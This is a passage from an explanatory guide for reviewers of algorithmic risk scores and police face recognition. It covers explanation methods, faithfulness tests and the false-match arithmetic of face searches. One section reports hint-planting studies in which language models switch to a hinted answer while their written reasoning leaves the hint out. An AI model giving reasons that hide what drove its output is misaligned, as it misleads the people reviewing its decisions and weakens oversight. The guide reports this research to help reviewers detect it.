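Wachter and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend giving people several counterfactuals. If a tool has few inputs, a technician can find every counterfactual. For the nine-factor Public Safety Assessment, Yacoby's team checked every combination of factor values. They kept the combinations that were internally consistent, differed from the defendant's record by one change, and led to a different recommendation.

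The answer also depends on how the technician measures distance. Wachter's team found this with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam scores and race. The team looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. A plain measure of distance produced impossible records, including one with a previous grade average of −1.6. When they divided each change by the amount that the input typically varies, the search changed exam scores rather than previous grades. This correction can fail for yes-or-no inputs, because the typical variation is zero whenever most people have the same answer, and someone then has to decide how large a change from "yes" to "no" is.

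In the law school example, the search changed both race and exam score for the two Black students, which showed that their predictions depended on race. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score, although the model was the same. A reviewer checking for discrimination can therefore treat a counterfactual that mentions race as evidence that race affected the output, but can't treat the absence of race as evidence that it had no effect.

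A reviewer who suspects a particular error can have that entry corrected and the model rerun without a search, as in the Brussels case.

### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the output whatever the person's other inputs are. It shows which facts about the person were enough to produce the result.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) judges a rule by two measures, precision and coverage. Precision is the share, among cases that satisfy the rule, that get the same output as the person whose score is being explained, and it is typically required to be at least 95%. Coverage is the share of all cases to which the rule applies. The technician starts with no conditions and repeatedly adds the one that raises precision most. To estimate precision, the technician keeps the chosen conditions fixed, fills in the other inputs from past records, and runs the model on the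 results. The search stops once a rule is very likely to meet the precision requirement.

If the technician gives all of the same 100 past defendants a missed court date and leaves their other input alone, only the 20 with a pending charge become high risk, so the precision of that rule is 20%. Giving them all a pending charge instead makes 30 high risk, for a precision of 30%. Giving them all both conditions makes all 100 high risk, so the precision is 100% and the anchor for the defendant is "missed court date and pending charge". This anchor applies to 10 of the 100 and, unlike the single counterfactual, includes both factors.

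The choice of past records matters as much here as the choice of reference person does for Shapley values. Suppose the technician uses records from a unit that handles people arrested while on bail, and 96 of the 100 people have a pending charge. A missed court date is then enough to make 96% of them high risk, and the search can stop at "missed court date". A reviewer might conclude that the pending charge didn't matter, when almost everyone in the comparison had one.

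Ribeiro's team applied the anchor method to a model that predicted whether people released from prison would be arrested again. One anchor for a prediction of rearrest was that the person was male, Black and unmarried, had one to five priors, and had committed a crime that was not against property. The team concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. The anchor is a good reason to investigate, but it shows only that these facts together were enough to produce the prediction. To find out whether race affected a particular man's result, a technician would have to change that input and run his case again.

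A rule can also be perfectly precise but useless. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Nothing Else Matters*, an earlier paper on the same idea, that a long enough list of conditions will fit only the person in question. A reviewer should therefore ask for coverage as well as precision. Cases close to the threshold, which are often the ones people dispute, are likely to need long anchors.

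### Tracing a score to the training data

All four methods change the person's inputs and leave the model as it is. Influence functions instead estimate how the output would change if one case had been missing from the model's training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted this technique from statistics. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a positive influence score means the model would probably be less confident in its output without the training case, and a negative score means it would be more confident.

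Identifying the training cases that most influenced a score can help a reviewer who doubts the model's rule rather than the person's record. If the most influential cases behind the defendant's score came from a courthouse that recorded canceled hearings as missed ones, the model may have learned too high a penalty. But removing one case from a very large dataset rarely changes much, so a pattern among the influential cases is usually more useful than any single case. The technique also requires the training data and access to the model's internal calculations, which often only the vendor has.

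### What the explanations leave open

None of these methods can show whether an input is true. If a clerk entered another woman's missed court date on the defendant's record, the Shapley value of that entry is still 35 points, and the anchor still includes it. The explanation can help the reviewer decide which records to check first, but the reviewer has to check them against the court file.

The methods also do not show that an input caused the behavior the model predicts. The 35 points describe how the formula treats a missed court date, not how missing one hearing affects a person's chances of missing the next. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the difference with someone who considers a person trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. It may be true that a different birthday would have changed this opinion, but that is not evidence that star signs affect honesty. For the same reason,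 a counterfactual does not guarantee recourse. If the defendant's pending charge is dismissed, her score will fall, but that does not show she has become more likely to attend court.

An explanation of a risk score does not show whether the score was right. Two defendants with identical records get identical explanations, even if one later attends every hearing and the other leaves the state. The main factor in the score may also differ from the main factor in the judge's decision. The judge may have seen only the words "high risk", or ignored the score and detained the defendant because of something a witness said. Evidence about the judge's reasoning has to come from the case record.

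An explanation of one person's score is also a poor guide to other people's scores. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that common explanation methods may reveal nothing about a model's other predictions if there is no limit on the model's complexity.

### Choosing a method

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) recommends asking which specific question a method can answer rather than whether its result counts as an "explanation". For someone reviewing a risk score, the right method depends on what they need to know and how much access the agency or vendor allows.

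| Reviewer's question | Method | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did a suspected error change the score? | Correct the input and rerun | One run of the original version |
| Which changes would have avoided the "high risk" label? | Counterfactual search, with several answers | Many runs |
| Why did this person score higher than a particular other person or group? | Shapley values | Many runs and a stated reference |
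| Which inputs have the most effect around this case? | LIME | Many runs |
| Which facts were enough to produce this output? | Anchors | Many runs and suitable past records |
| Did faulty training cases shape the score? | Influence functions | Training data and the model's internals |

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) recommends first establishing who needs the explanation and what harm the system could do, then choosing a technical tool. A defendant deciding whether to challenge her record can use a short list of counterfactuals. An expert witness needs the full set of runs, with the model version, reference and weights, so that another expert can repeat the work.

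If the vendor won't allow any runs, none of the methods in the table works on the original model. The reviewer can still compare similar cases, as Glenn Rodríguez did, or ask the vendor to do specific runs and send the results in writing.

When only a few runs are possible, the reviewer should use them on the disputed inputs, first correcting each one separately and then correcting them together. The joint run is needed because some models give a high score to anyone with either of two factors. If a person's record wrongly lists both, correcting only one does not change the score, so separate corrections make both errors look harmless.

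## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Reviewers often receive an explanation that someone else has computed. A police force might disclose a chart showing that prior arrests accounted for most of a man's risk score. Even if the force computed the chart honestly, it may be wrong about the model and still look as sensible as an accurate one.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues trained a model on breast cancer data until it was 96% accurate. They then trained the same type of model on random labels, so that it had nothing real to learn, and computed Shapley values for both. The two sets were hard to tell apart. Each may have been faithful to its own model, but anyone who found the first convincing would probably have found the second convincing too, so the only way to test an explanation is to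 compare it with what the model does.

### Checking an explanation against the model's outputs

An explanation that gives points to inputs implies a prediction. If a missed court date gets 35 points, the score should fall by about 35 when a technician removes it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, describe a measure called infidelity that compares such predictions with the model's actual behavior:

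infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The technician chooses a set of test changes, reruns the model for each and averages the squared errors in the explanation's predictions. A lower average means a more faithful explanation.

Take the defendant who scored 70 because she had both a missed court date and a pending charge. Her score falls by 50 without the missed date, by 40 without the charge and by 60 without either. LIME and Shapley values gave several different explanations of that score, and four of them do as follows:

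| Explanation (missed date / pending charge) | Error without missed date | Error without charge | Error without both | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a person with neither (35 / 25) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 150 |
| LIME, moderate weights (40 / 30) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| LIME, almost no weight on altered copies (50 / 40) | 0 | 0 | 30 | 300 |
| Shapley values, compared with a person with a missed date only (0 / 40) | 50 | 0 | 20 | 967 |

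The 40/30 explanation does best when all three changes count equally. If the technician tested only one change at a time, 50/40 would be perfect. The 0/40 explanation does worst, although its arithmetic is correct, because it was calculated for a group in which everyone had missed a court date. A reviewer therefore learns little from an infidelity figure without knowing which changes the technician tested.

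Other measures of faithfulness exist, and they often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. They recommend using several measures and reporting where the results differ.

The altered records used in the test should also describe people who could exist. If a technician sets a man's age to zero but leaves his four convictions in place, the record resembles no one in the model's training data, and the model's output may be meaningless. A large fall in the score would then not show how much his real age mattered.

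### Why explanations of the same output differ

Chugh and colleagues trace the differences between LIME runs on the same case to the limited number of altered copies, the random choice of copies, the poor fit of the simple formula, and noise in the model's outputs. Using more copies reduces only the first two problems.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, notes that a small change in a person's data can also change the explanation, even when the prediction stays the same. For example, two defendants born a week apart, with otherwise identical records, could get the same score but different main reasons for it.

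The format of an input can affect an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the explanations produced when a model receives an input such as age as an exact number or in bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in the worst condition, Shapley values changed substantially in 94% of cases while the class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than using bands did. A reviewer can put more trust in "age ranked second" than in "age added 12 points", provided the ranking holds when the method is rerun.

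Different methods disagree more sharply. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared how six attribution methods ranked inputs on four tasks. The median correlation between rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one person's predicted income, with the same model and data. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of 12 inputs, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest.

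Some of this disagreement is harmless, so Sarpong and Commey suggest ruling out ordinary causes before treating it as real. The technician should check that both methods explain the same output, such as the score rather than the label, group the inputs in the same way, use the same reference person, and handle missing inputs alike. The technician should also give each method more samples to see whether the difference shrinks.

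The person running a method also chooses its settings, such as LIME's weights or the distance measure for counterfactuals. Even with the settings fixed, a counterfactual search can return many answers. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. An agency that has to disclose only one could choose the one that gives that person the least to dispute.

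### Explanations taken from a substitute model

A vendor may refuse access to its model, or the agency may have deleted the version it used. An expert might then train a substitute on similar data and explain the substitute instead. Even if the substitute gives the same prediction, it may do so for different reasons.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested this assumption on 24 datasets. The study trained four models built from decision trees, which sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, and one logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. It compared the models' Shapley values only for cases where all five made the same prediction. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between tree models and 0.42 between tree models and the regression.

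In one of the datasets, from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, one of the tree models and the regression rated some of the same defendants high risk, but the main factor was prior convictions in the tree model and age in the regression. A defense lawyer given the first explanation would check the criminal record, while one given the second might object to punishing the defendant for being young. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the most important feature changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. It argues that such instability is mathematically inevitable when inputs are closely correlated, as age and the number of past convictions may be.

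Thackshanaramana proposes scoring the reliability of each person's explanation by averaging the correlations between explanations from several models that agree on the prediction. A further model had an 89.2% chance of agreeing with the explanation when the score was above 0.7, and a 34.1% chance when it was below 0.5. The score for one defendant in the COMPAS data was 0.38, and Thackshanaramana would send such a case to a human reviewer instead of giving any model's explanation as the official reason.

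The score has no formal guarantee, and it measures agreement among models rather than faithfulness to the model the agency used. A reviewer with access to the agency's model should explain that model, even if every substitute disagrees with it. If only substitutes are available, a low score is a good reason to give their explanations almost no weight.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

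Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. Developers debugging their own model want the most useful explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan may want an explanation that the applicant cannot use against it. A police force defending an arrest may likewise want one that the arrested person cannot use against it.

They argue that an explanation can help someone contest a decision only if it is correct. For a complicated model, though, there is no single correct way to divide the score among the inputs. Several methods, settings and reference groups are defensible, and they give different answers. The agency can therefore choose the explanation that suits it, and an outsider has no correct explanation to check it against. The agency can do this without tampering with the system, although researchers have also shown that people can deliberately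 build systems that give misleading explanations.

The choice of model gives the agency still more freedom. Bordt and colleagues trained two types of model on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. An agency can defend either model by pointing to its accuracy. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

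Bordt and colleagues then consider an outside examiner who can submit any hypothetical person to the system and get back a decision and an explanation, but cannot see the code or the training data. She can check whether the explanations match the model's behavior and whether they stay stable when the person's details change slightly. But Bordt and colleagues argue that she no longer needs the explanations, because she could use the same access to test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups in a dataset she chooses.

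If she also has the source code and training data, she can check that the agency implemented its explanation method properly and chose sensible settings, which would expose manipulation. She can also retrain the model and compute her own explanations. She still can't say which explanation is correct, and she would struggle to show that the agency should have chosen a different model of equal accuracy. Bordt and colleagues again advise her to ignore the agency's explanations and run her own tests.

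Their case is persuasive for charts that divide a score among the inputs, but less so for claims that a single run of the model can settle. For example, one run can show whether "Without the missed court date, her score would have been 20" is true of the model, no matter who says it or why.

Ignoring explanations is also better advice for an auditor looking for discrimination across thousands of cases than for a lawyer with one client. If the model has 300 inputs and the agency allows only 20 runs, the lawyer has to choose which inputs to test. The agency's explanation can suggest some, as long as she keeps in mind that it came from the agency and also tests inputs it leaves out.

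### What an honest explanation reveals about the rest of the model

People often use an explanation of one case to predict how a model will treat others. Günther and colleagues, a team that includes two researchers from the 2022 paper, ask when this is justified. In results first published in 2025, they assume that the agency is honest and computes every explanation exactly.

Suppose a reviewer knows what type of model an agency uses and what score it gave one defendant. Many possible models of that type would give her the same score. Call this set F_predict. Some of them would also produce the same explanation, and these form a smaller set, F_explain. The reviewer then draws a random sample of other people, S, and considers every combination of outputs that each set of models could give them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero:

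possible outputs of F_explain on S ⊊ possible outputs of F_predict on S

The symbol ⊊ means that the left side lacks at least one combination found on the right, so the explanation has ruled out something about how the model treats other people. This is a weak requirement, since one excluded combination is enough.

Common explanations fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex, because such a model can treat the defendant one way and people very similar to her any other way. Suppose she learns that she would have been rated low risk with one fewer arrest. If the model's ratings change slowly from person to person, people who closely resemble that hypothetical version of her will also be rated low risk. But if the model can be arbitrarily complex, someone with that shorter record who is a month older could be rated high risk.

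Different methods give informative explanations under different conditions. A gradient (first row below) is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. LIME works in a similar way. The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of checks it applies to any one person.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth models in general, even with a limit on how fast the score can change | The score can't change too fast, and its rate of change can't shift abruptly |
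| Shapley values | Trees of unlimited depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if precision is below 100% | The depth has a known limit, or precision is exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth and continuous models, if a closer counterfactual might exist | The depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

A counterfactual is also informative if the score can't change faster than a known rate and the explanation includes the hypothetical person's score. In practice, search programs rarely guarantee finding the closest counterfactual, and the usual precision target for anchors is 95%, not 100%.

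Günther and colleagues prove that if one explanation is uninformative under these conditions, any finite number of explanations is also uninformative, with a small technical exception for overlapping anchors. An agency that published explanations for 10,000 defendants would still not have ruled anything out about the next defendant.

These theorems cover tables of data, not images or text, and assume inputs that vary continuously. If a tool has only a few yes-or-no inputs, a technician can list every possible record and its score. The theorems also concern only what a reviewer can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave for later research whether many explanations together could still show that some behavior is more likely. They accept that explanations can be useful clues, for example when developers are looking for faults.

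Given this result, a reviewer should not generalize from one explanation of a complex police model's score. If a force's explanation of one man's score gives his address no points, the model may still use his neighbor's address when it scores the neighbor, and it might use the man's own address if he were a year older. To learn how the model treats other people, the reviewer has to run it on their data.

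The reviewer can also ask the vendor what limits it placed on the model's complexity, and have an expert confirm them. A tree of depth 3 sorts people into at most eight groups, so the reviewer can learn a fair amount from one group. A tree of depth 30 can have more than a billion groups. Many products add up the results of hundreds of shallow trees, and the sum can be as complex as one very deep tree. A vendor's assurance that no single tree is deeper than 6 is therefore not much help.

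None of this weakens a direct test of a disputed entry. If a technician removes the missed court date and the original model returns 20, that is the model's score for the disputed record without that entry, and the result can be used without generalizing to other records.

### Whether a post hoc explanation can support a challenge

Leonelli goes further than Günther and colleagues, claiming that post hoc explanations "cannot support genuine contestability". In Leonelli's account, contesting a decision means examining the reasoning behind it and challenging a specific point. LIME and SHAP have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning, so a person who disputes their results is disputing someone else's approximation of that reasoning.

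This criticism is fair to LIME, which explains a decision with a simple formula separate from the model. It is less fair to Shapley values, which are calculated from the model's own outputs, although the rule for dividing the points among the inputs is a convention. It does not apply to rerunning the original model with one entry corrected, because the new score is the model's own output.

Glenn Rodríguez's case shows that a person can dispute an algorithmic assessment without an explanation of it. Nobody had explained COMPAS's reasoning to him, but another prisoner's reassessment gave him a specific point to dispute, the answer to question 19. His challenge later stalled because nobody reassessed him, and a better explanation would not have fixed that.

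Leonelli is right about challenges to the rule itself. Rodríguez could learn from reruns that an evaluator's opinion outweighed the official record, but not whether Northpointe had a good reason for designing the tool that way.

Leonelli proposes instead that experts set out the relevant facts and probabilities in a network before the system makes any decisions. The network would do the reasoning, and a language model would only translate between the network and ordinary text. Leonelli acknowledges that reliable translation is still unsolved.

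### Language models that state their own reasons

A detective might ask a language model to rank a list of tips and get back a ranking with a paragraph of reasons. The model generates those reasons itself, without a separate explanation method, and they can leave out the factor that decided the ranking.

Researchers test for this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic that used six kinds of hint with multiple-choice questions. The test has four steps:

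1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favors it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that longer reasoning is more complete.

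Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers had released them for anyone to run. With 498 questions and six kinds of hint, this took 41,832 runs, and in 10,276 of them the model switched to the hinted wrong answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably better. The kind of hint also made a large difference:

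| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Models least often acknowledged the two kinds of hint that are most likely to occur in police work. A detective may mention whom the team suspects, or paste in the model's conclusion from the day before. Either could influence a ranking without appearing in the reasons the model gives for it.

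The exact percentages are less certain. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a different method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. All 12 models date from early 2026 or before, and they were tested on exam questions rather than police files. The experiments show that omissions are common, but they can't be used to calculate the error rate of a particular police tool.

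Many models write a long working text before their final answer, and a reviewer should ask the agency for both. Using a rougher count of keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Some companies release only a summary of the working text, which may omit the same things as the final answer.

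If the working text mentions the detective's suspicion, the reviewer has something to investigate, but the suspicion may still have affected the ranking even if the text doesn't mention it. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The reviewer can use the hint test on a single case. A technician removes the detective's remark from the original request, runs the request again and compares the rankings. Because a language model's output often varies from run to run, the technician should run the request perhaps 20 times with the remark and 20 times without it. If the suspect's tip comes first in 18 of the runs with the remark and in only 5 of the runs without it, the remark affected the ranking, whatever reasons the model gave.

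Examining a model's internal calculations may eventually reveal more. Young mentions experiments that search inside the model for information about whether an answer is correct that is missing from the written reasoning. This could help an expert find omissions, but it requires access to the model's internals, and finding information there does not prove that the answer depended on it. For now, a reviewer will usually learn more by changing the request and running it again.

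### A test sequence for reviewers

The steps below are for a technician who has the original version of the model and has reproduced the logged output. The technician starts with the agency's explanation and tries to disprove it.

1. Repeat the explanation. Run the same method on the same case with the same settings, say ten times. If the main factor changes, increase the number of samples. If it still changes, don't rely on the ranking.
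2. Vary the settings. Get the agency's settings and try reasonable alternatives, including another reference person and another way of weighting the altered copies. Keep a list of the conclusions that survive.
3. Compare methods. Use at least one that works differently, and make sure that both explain the same output.
4. Change the named input and rerun the model. Use a realistic value, and compare the change in the score with the change that the explanation predicts. Then do the same with inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant, because an explanation can be right about what it names and still omit something that mattered more.
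5. Report disagreement. List every run, including those that don't fit the conclusion. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting such results includes the model, the output explained, the reference, the number of samples and the random seeds.

Suppose the court in the earlier example says that the defendant's pending charge added 40 points and her missed court date added none. The technician repeats the calculation ten times and gets the same result each time, so the explanation passes the first test. When the reference is a person with a clean record, the missed date gets 35 points and the charge gets 25. LIME also ranks the missed date first. When the technician removes the missed date and reruns the model, the score falls from 70 to 20.

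The reviewer can now report that removing either entry would have kept her from being rated high risk. The court's explanation is correct only when she is compared with other people who had missed a court date. Since the missed date is the entry she disputes, the reviewer should next check it against the court file.

If time or access is short, the fourth step matters most because it tests the model directly. If the agency allows no runs of the model, the reviewer should record the explanation as untested and not rely on it to uphold the decision.

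## Reviewing a face recognition match

A technician who reruns a face search on the original photograph can confirm that the software returned a particular person, but not whether that person is the one in the photograph, which is usually what the reviewer needs to know. In a dispute about a risk score, the technician can correct a wrong entry and see what changes, but a face search has no comparable entry for the person's face. The review depends mostly on how police ran the search and what other evidence they had.

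### How a search produces a name

Face recognition software turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a template or vector. It compares the vector of the uploaded picture, known as the probe image, with the vectors of stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score, as POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains.

A common way to score two vectors is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results:

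similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, scaled so that two identical vectors score 1. For a simpler example, suppose the probe's vector is (0.6, 0.8). A stored photograph with the vector (0.8, 0.6) scores (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96, and one with the vector (1, 0) scores 0.6. Reading the individual numbers doesn't help a reviewer, because they don't stand for features such as the width of the nose.

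The software can turn the scores into a candidate list by returning either every photograph that scores above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-scoring photographs, such as the top 20. A fixed-length list always contains somebody, even if the offender's photograph is not in the database.

British police use face recognition software to search custody photographs in the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. A trained operator compares the returned images with the image police submitted and passes any match to an investigator, who checks it again. Both are supposed to treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and to look for corroboration before acting on it.

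### What a similarity score means

The "93% match" that led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that he was the man in the picture. The software calculates the score from two images alone, by measuring how close the vectors representing them are. The probability that both images show the same person also depends on other facts, such as how many other people's photographs police searched and whether the offender's was among them. If it wasn't, every candidate is wrong, regardless of score.

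Vendors use different scales for match scores. A score of 0.8 from one product may be weaker evidence than 0.6 from another, so a reviewer can't interpret a score without knowing the product, the version and how often photos of two different people score at least that high in tests.

### How many wrong candidates to expect

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. Suppose it is one in a million. That sounds very safe, but a single search makes millions of comparisons. POST puts the number of facial records in the Police National Database at over 16.5 million, so the average number of wrong candidates per search is:

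16,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5

With the same false match rate, the number of wrong candidates grows with the database:

| Stored images | Average number of wrong candidates |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 |
| 16.5 million | 16.5 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 |

Now suppose the offender has one photograph in the police database and the software finds it. The list then holds about 17 people, one of whom is the offender. Before anyone considers the ranking or other evidence, each person has roughly a 6% chance of being the offender. If there was only a 50% chance that the offender was in the database, each person's chance falls to about 3%.

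The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration, not a measurement of the British software. The calculation applies that rate to every comparison, although a blurred probe or a database full of similar-looking people can raise it. It also assumes that the software compares the probe with every stored image, without first filtering by age or sex, and that each image shows a different person. Some people have several photographs on file, so 16 wrong images could mean fewer than 16 wrong people. The Home Office says about 19 million images are searchable, which would raise the average number of wrong images to about 19.

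The police could set a higher threshold. If that cut the false match rate to one in ten million, the average number of wrong candidates would fall below two, but the software would also miss more offenders whose photographs were poor or old.

An error rate can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what it is a percentage of. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts from live face recognition in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, and gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%. That rate evidently counts mistakes per face scanned. Ten alerts were wrong, or about one in 200, and this figure is more useful for someone officers stopped because of an alert. Neither figure applies to searches of the Police National Database, which use different software and far more stored images.

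### Tests of the British software

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the database. At the setting police use, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches where that person was in the test database. This result is useful to an investigator worried about missing someone, but much less informative for a person who says the match is wrong, because software that returned every photograph in the database would score 100%.

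A better figure for that person is the false positive identification rate, normally the share of searches that return somebody when the right person is not in the database. POST reports that the 2025 tests found more false positives for Black and Asian people. Black women had the highest rate, 9.9% at a threshold of 0.8. If the same rate held in practice, about 99 of every 1,000 searches for Black women who weren't in the database would return at least one innocent person. The rate depends on the threshold and the size of the database, so a reviewer should ask for both before applying it to a real search.

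The Home Office's summary gave no figures by group. It said some groups were more likely to appear wrongly in the results "in a limited set of circumstances". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only around the time the results came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

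The results vary by algorithm, so the claim that "NPL found no bias" may hold for only some systems. In 2023 the laboratory tested the NEC algorithm that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used, and POST reports no difference in performance between population groups. The government has since bought an algorithm from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that Idemia's algorithm can run at settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. Those settings protect people only if police use them, so a reviewer needs to know which algorithm and setting produced the match.

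A higher false positive rate for one group does not show that a particular match is wrong, but it does make a false match more likely. If the software often confuses Black women with one another, a Black woman's appearance on the candidate list is weaker evidence against her than the same result would be against someone from a group with few false positives.

### What the police inspectorate found

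The Home Office responded to the bias by saying that trained people check every result. It also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to examine how searches worked in practice. The inspectorate's report, published on November 11, 2026, undermines that response.

Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence that required further inquiries before they acted on it, according to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage. Some did not do enough to corroborate possible matches. In a small number of cases, officers "relied too heavily" on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors warned that this could lead to wrongful arrests and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

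They also found faults at the start of the process. Some users had uploaded blurred images or pictures with several faces in them. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which affects matches as well as privacy because the people in those photographs can still turn up as candidates.

The extracts don't give the number of wrongful arrests, but they show that a reviewer can't assume the official procedure was followed just because it exists. The case file should show who compared the images, what the investigator did next and whether any of it happened before the arrest.

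### What a heat map can add

A heat map is the usual way to explain a face match. It colors the parts of the face that most affected the similarity score. To make one, a technician can cover a small area of the probe image with a gray patch, rerun the comparison and record how far the score falls, then repeat this across the whole face.

Suppose two photographs score 0.84 and the threshold is 0.80:

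| Area covered | New score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Nose | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Chin | 0.83 | 0.01 |

The map will be brightest around the eyes, which means the score is sensitive to that area, not that the two people have the same eyes. A pair of brothers could produce the same map as two photographs of one man. The map also doesn't show how many other people in the database have similar eyes, which matters more to someone who has been wrongly identified.

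A gray square on a face can produce a misleading result, as an impossible record can in a test of a risk score. Part of the fall in the match score may come from the square itself rather than from hiding that part of the face. A technician can repeat the test with a blur or a patch of skin color instead. If the bright areas on the map move, the reviewer shouldn't rely on them.

A heat map is more useful for finding faults. If the brightest area is a cap, a watermark or a patch of glare, the software may have matched something other than the face. If an operator edited the probe, for example by sharpening it or filling in a hidden eye, a bright area over the edit would suggest that the match depended on it. The technician can check this by running the unedited image. In the example, the nose matters too, because covering it lowers the score below the threshold.

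A police force that wants a court to give heat maps more weight should test whether they help trained examiners. The examiners would judge pairs of photographs with known answers, some with a map and some without, including many pairs of lookalikes. The maps would be worth having if they reduced wrong identifications, but harmful if they only made examiners more confident. Examiners' agreement that a map looks sensible would be very weak evidence that it helps.

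### Which evidence is worth most

| What to ask for | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, edited versions and stored photograph | Whether there was enough detail to compare | Two lookalikes can match in sharp pictures |
| Threshold and length of list | Whether the search would have returned somebody anyway | Whether this candidate is the offender |
| Full candidate list with scores | Whether other people matched as well or better | Whether the offender is on the list at all |
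| Error rates by group | How often similar searches return the wrong people | Whether this search did |
| Independent evidence | Whether the person was, or could have been, at the scene | Nothing, if police never looked for it |

Independent evidence is the most useful, because it can show that the match is wrong even if the reviewer knows nothing about the software. The candidate list is the next most useful. If the first candidate scored 0.93 and the second 0.71, police had some reason to concentrate on the first, but if the next five all scored 0.92, they needed a reason to ignore those five. This is why the defense in the Arteaga case wanted the other candidates.

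The quality of the stored photographs matters too. A review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found that a "sizeable portion" of the images Police Scotland collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, as Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches* reports. If the offender's stored photograph is one of these, the search may miss the offender and return only people who look similar.

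A second look at the face is weak corroboration, though police sometimes use it to support a match. The software picked the candidate out of millions of people for resembling the offender, so an operator who then finds the two faces alike has mostly confirmed that the software found a resemblance. A witness who picks the candidate from a lineup is also weak corroboration, particularly if nobody else in the lineup came from the search. Evidence such as a phone's location, a fingerprint or a work schedule doesn't depend on the resemblance.

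### The arrest of Robert Dillon

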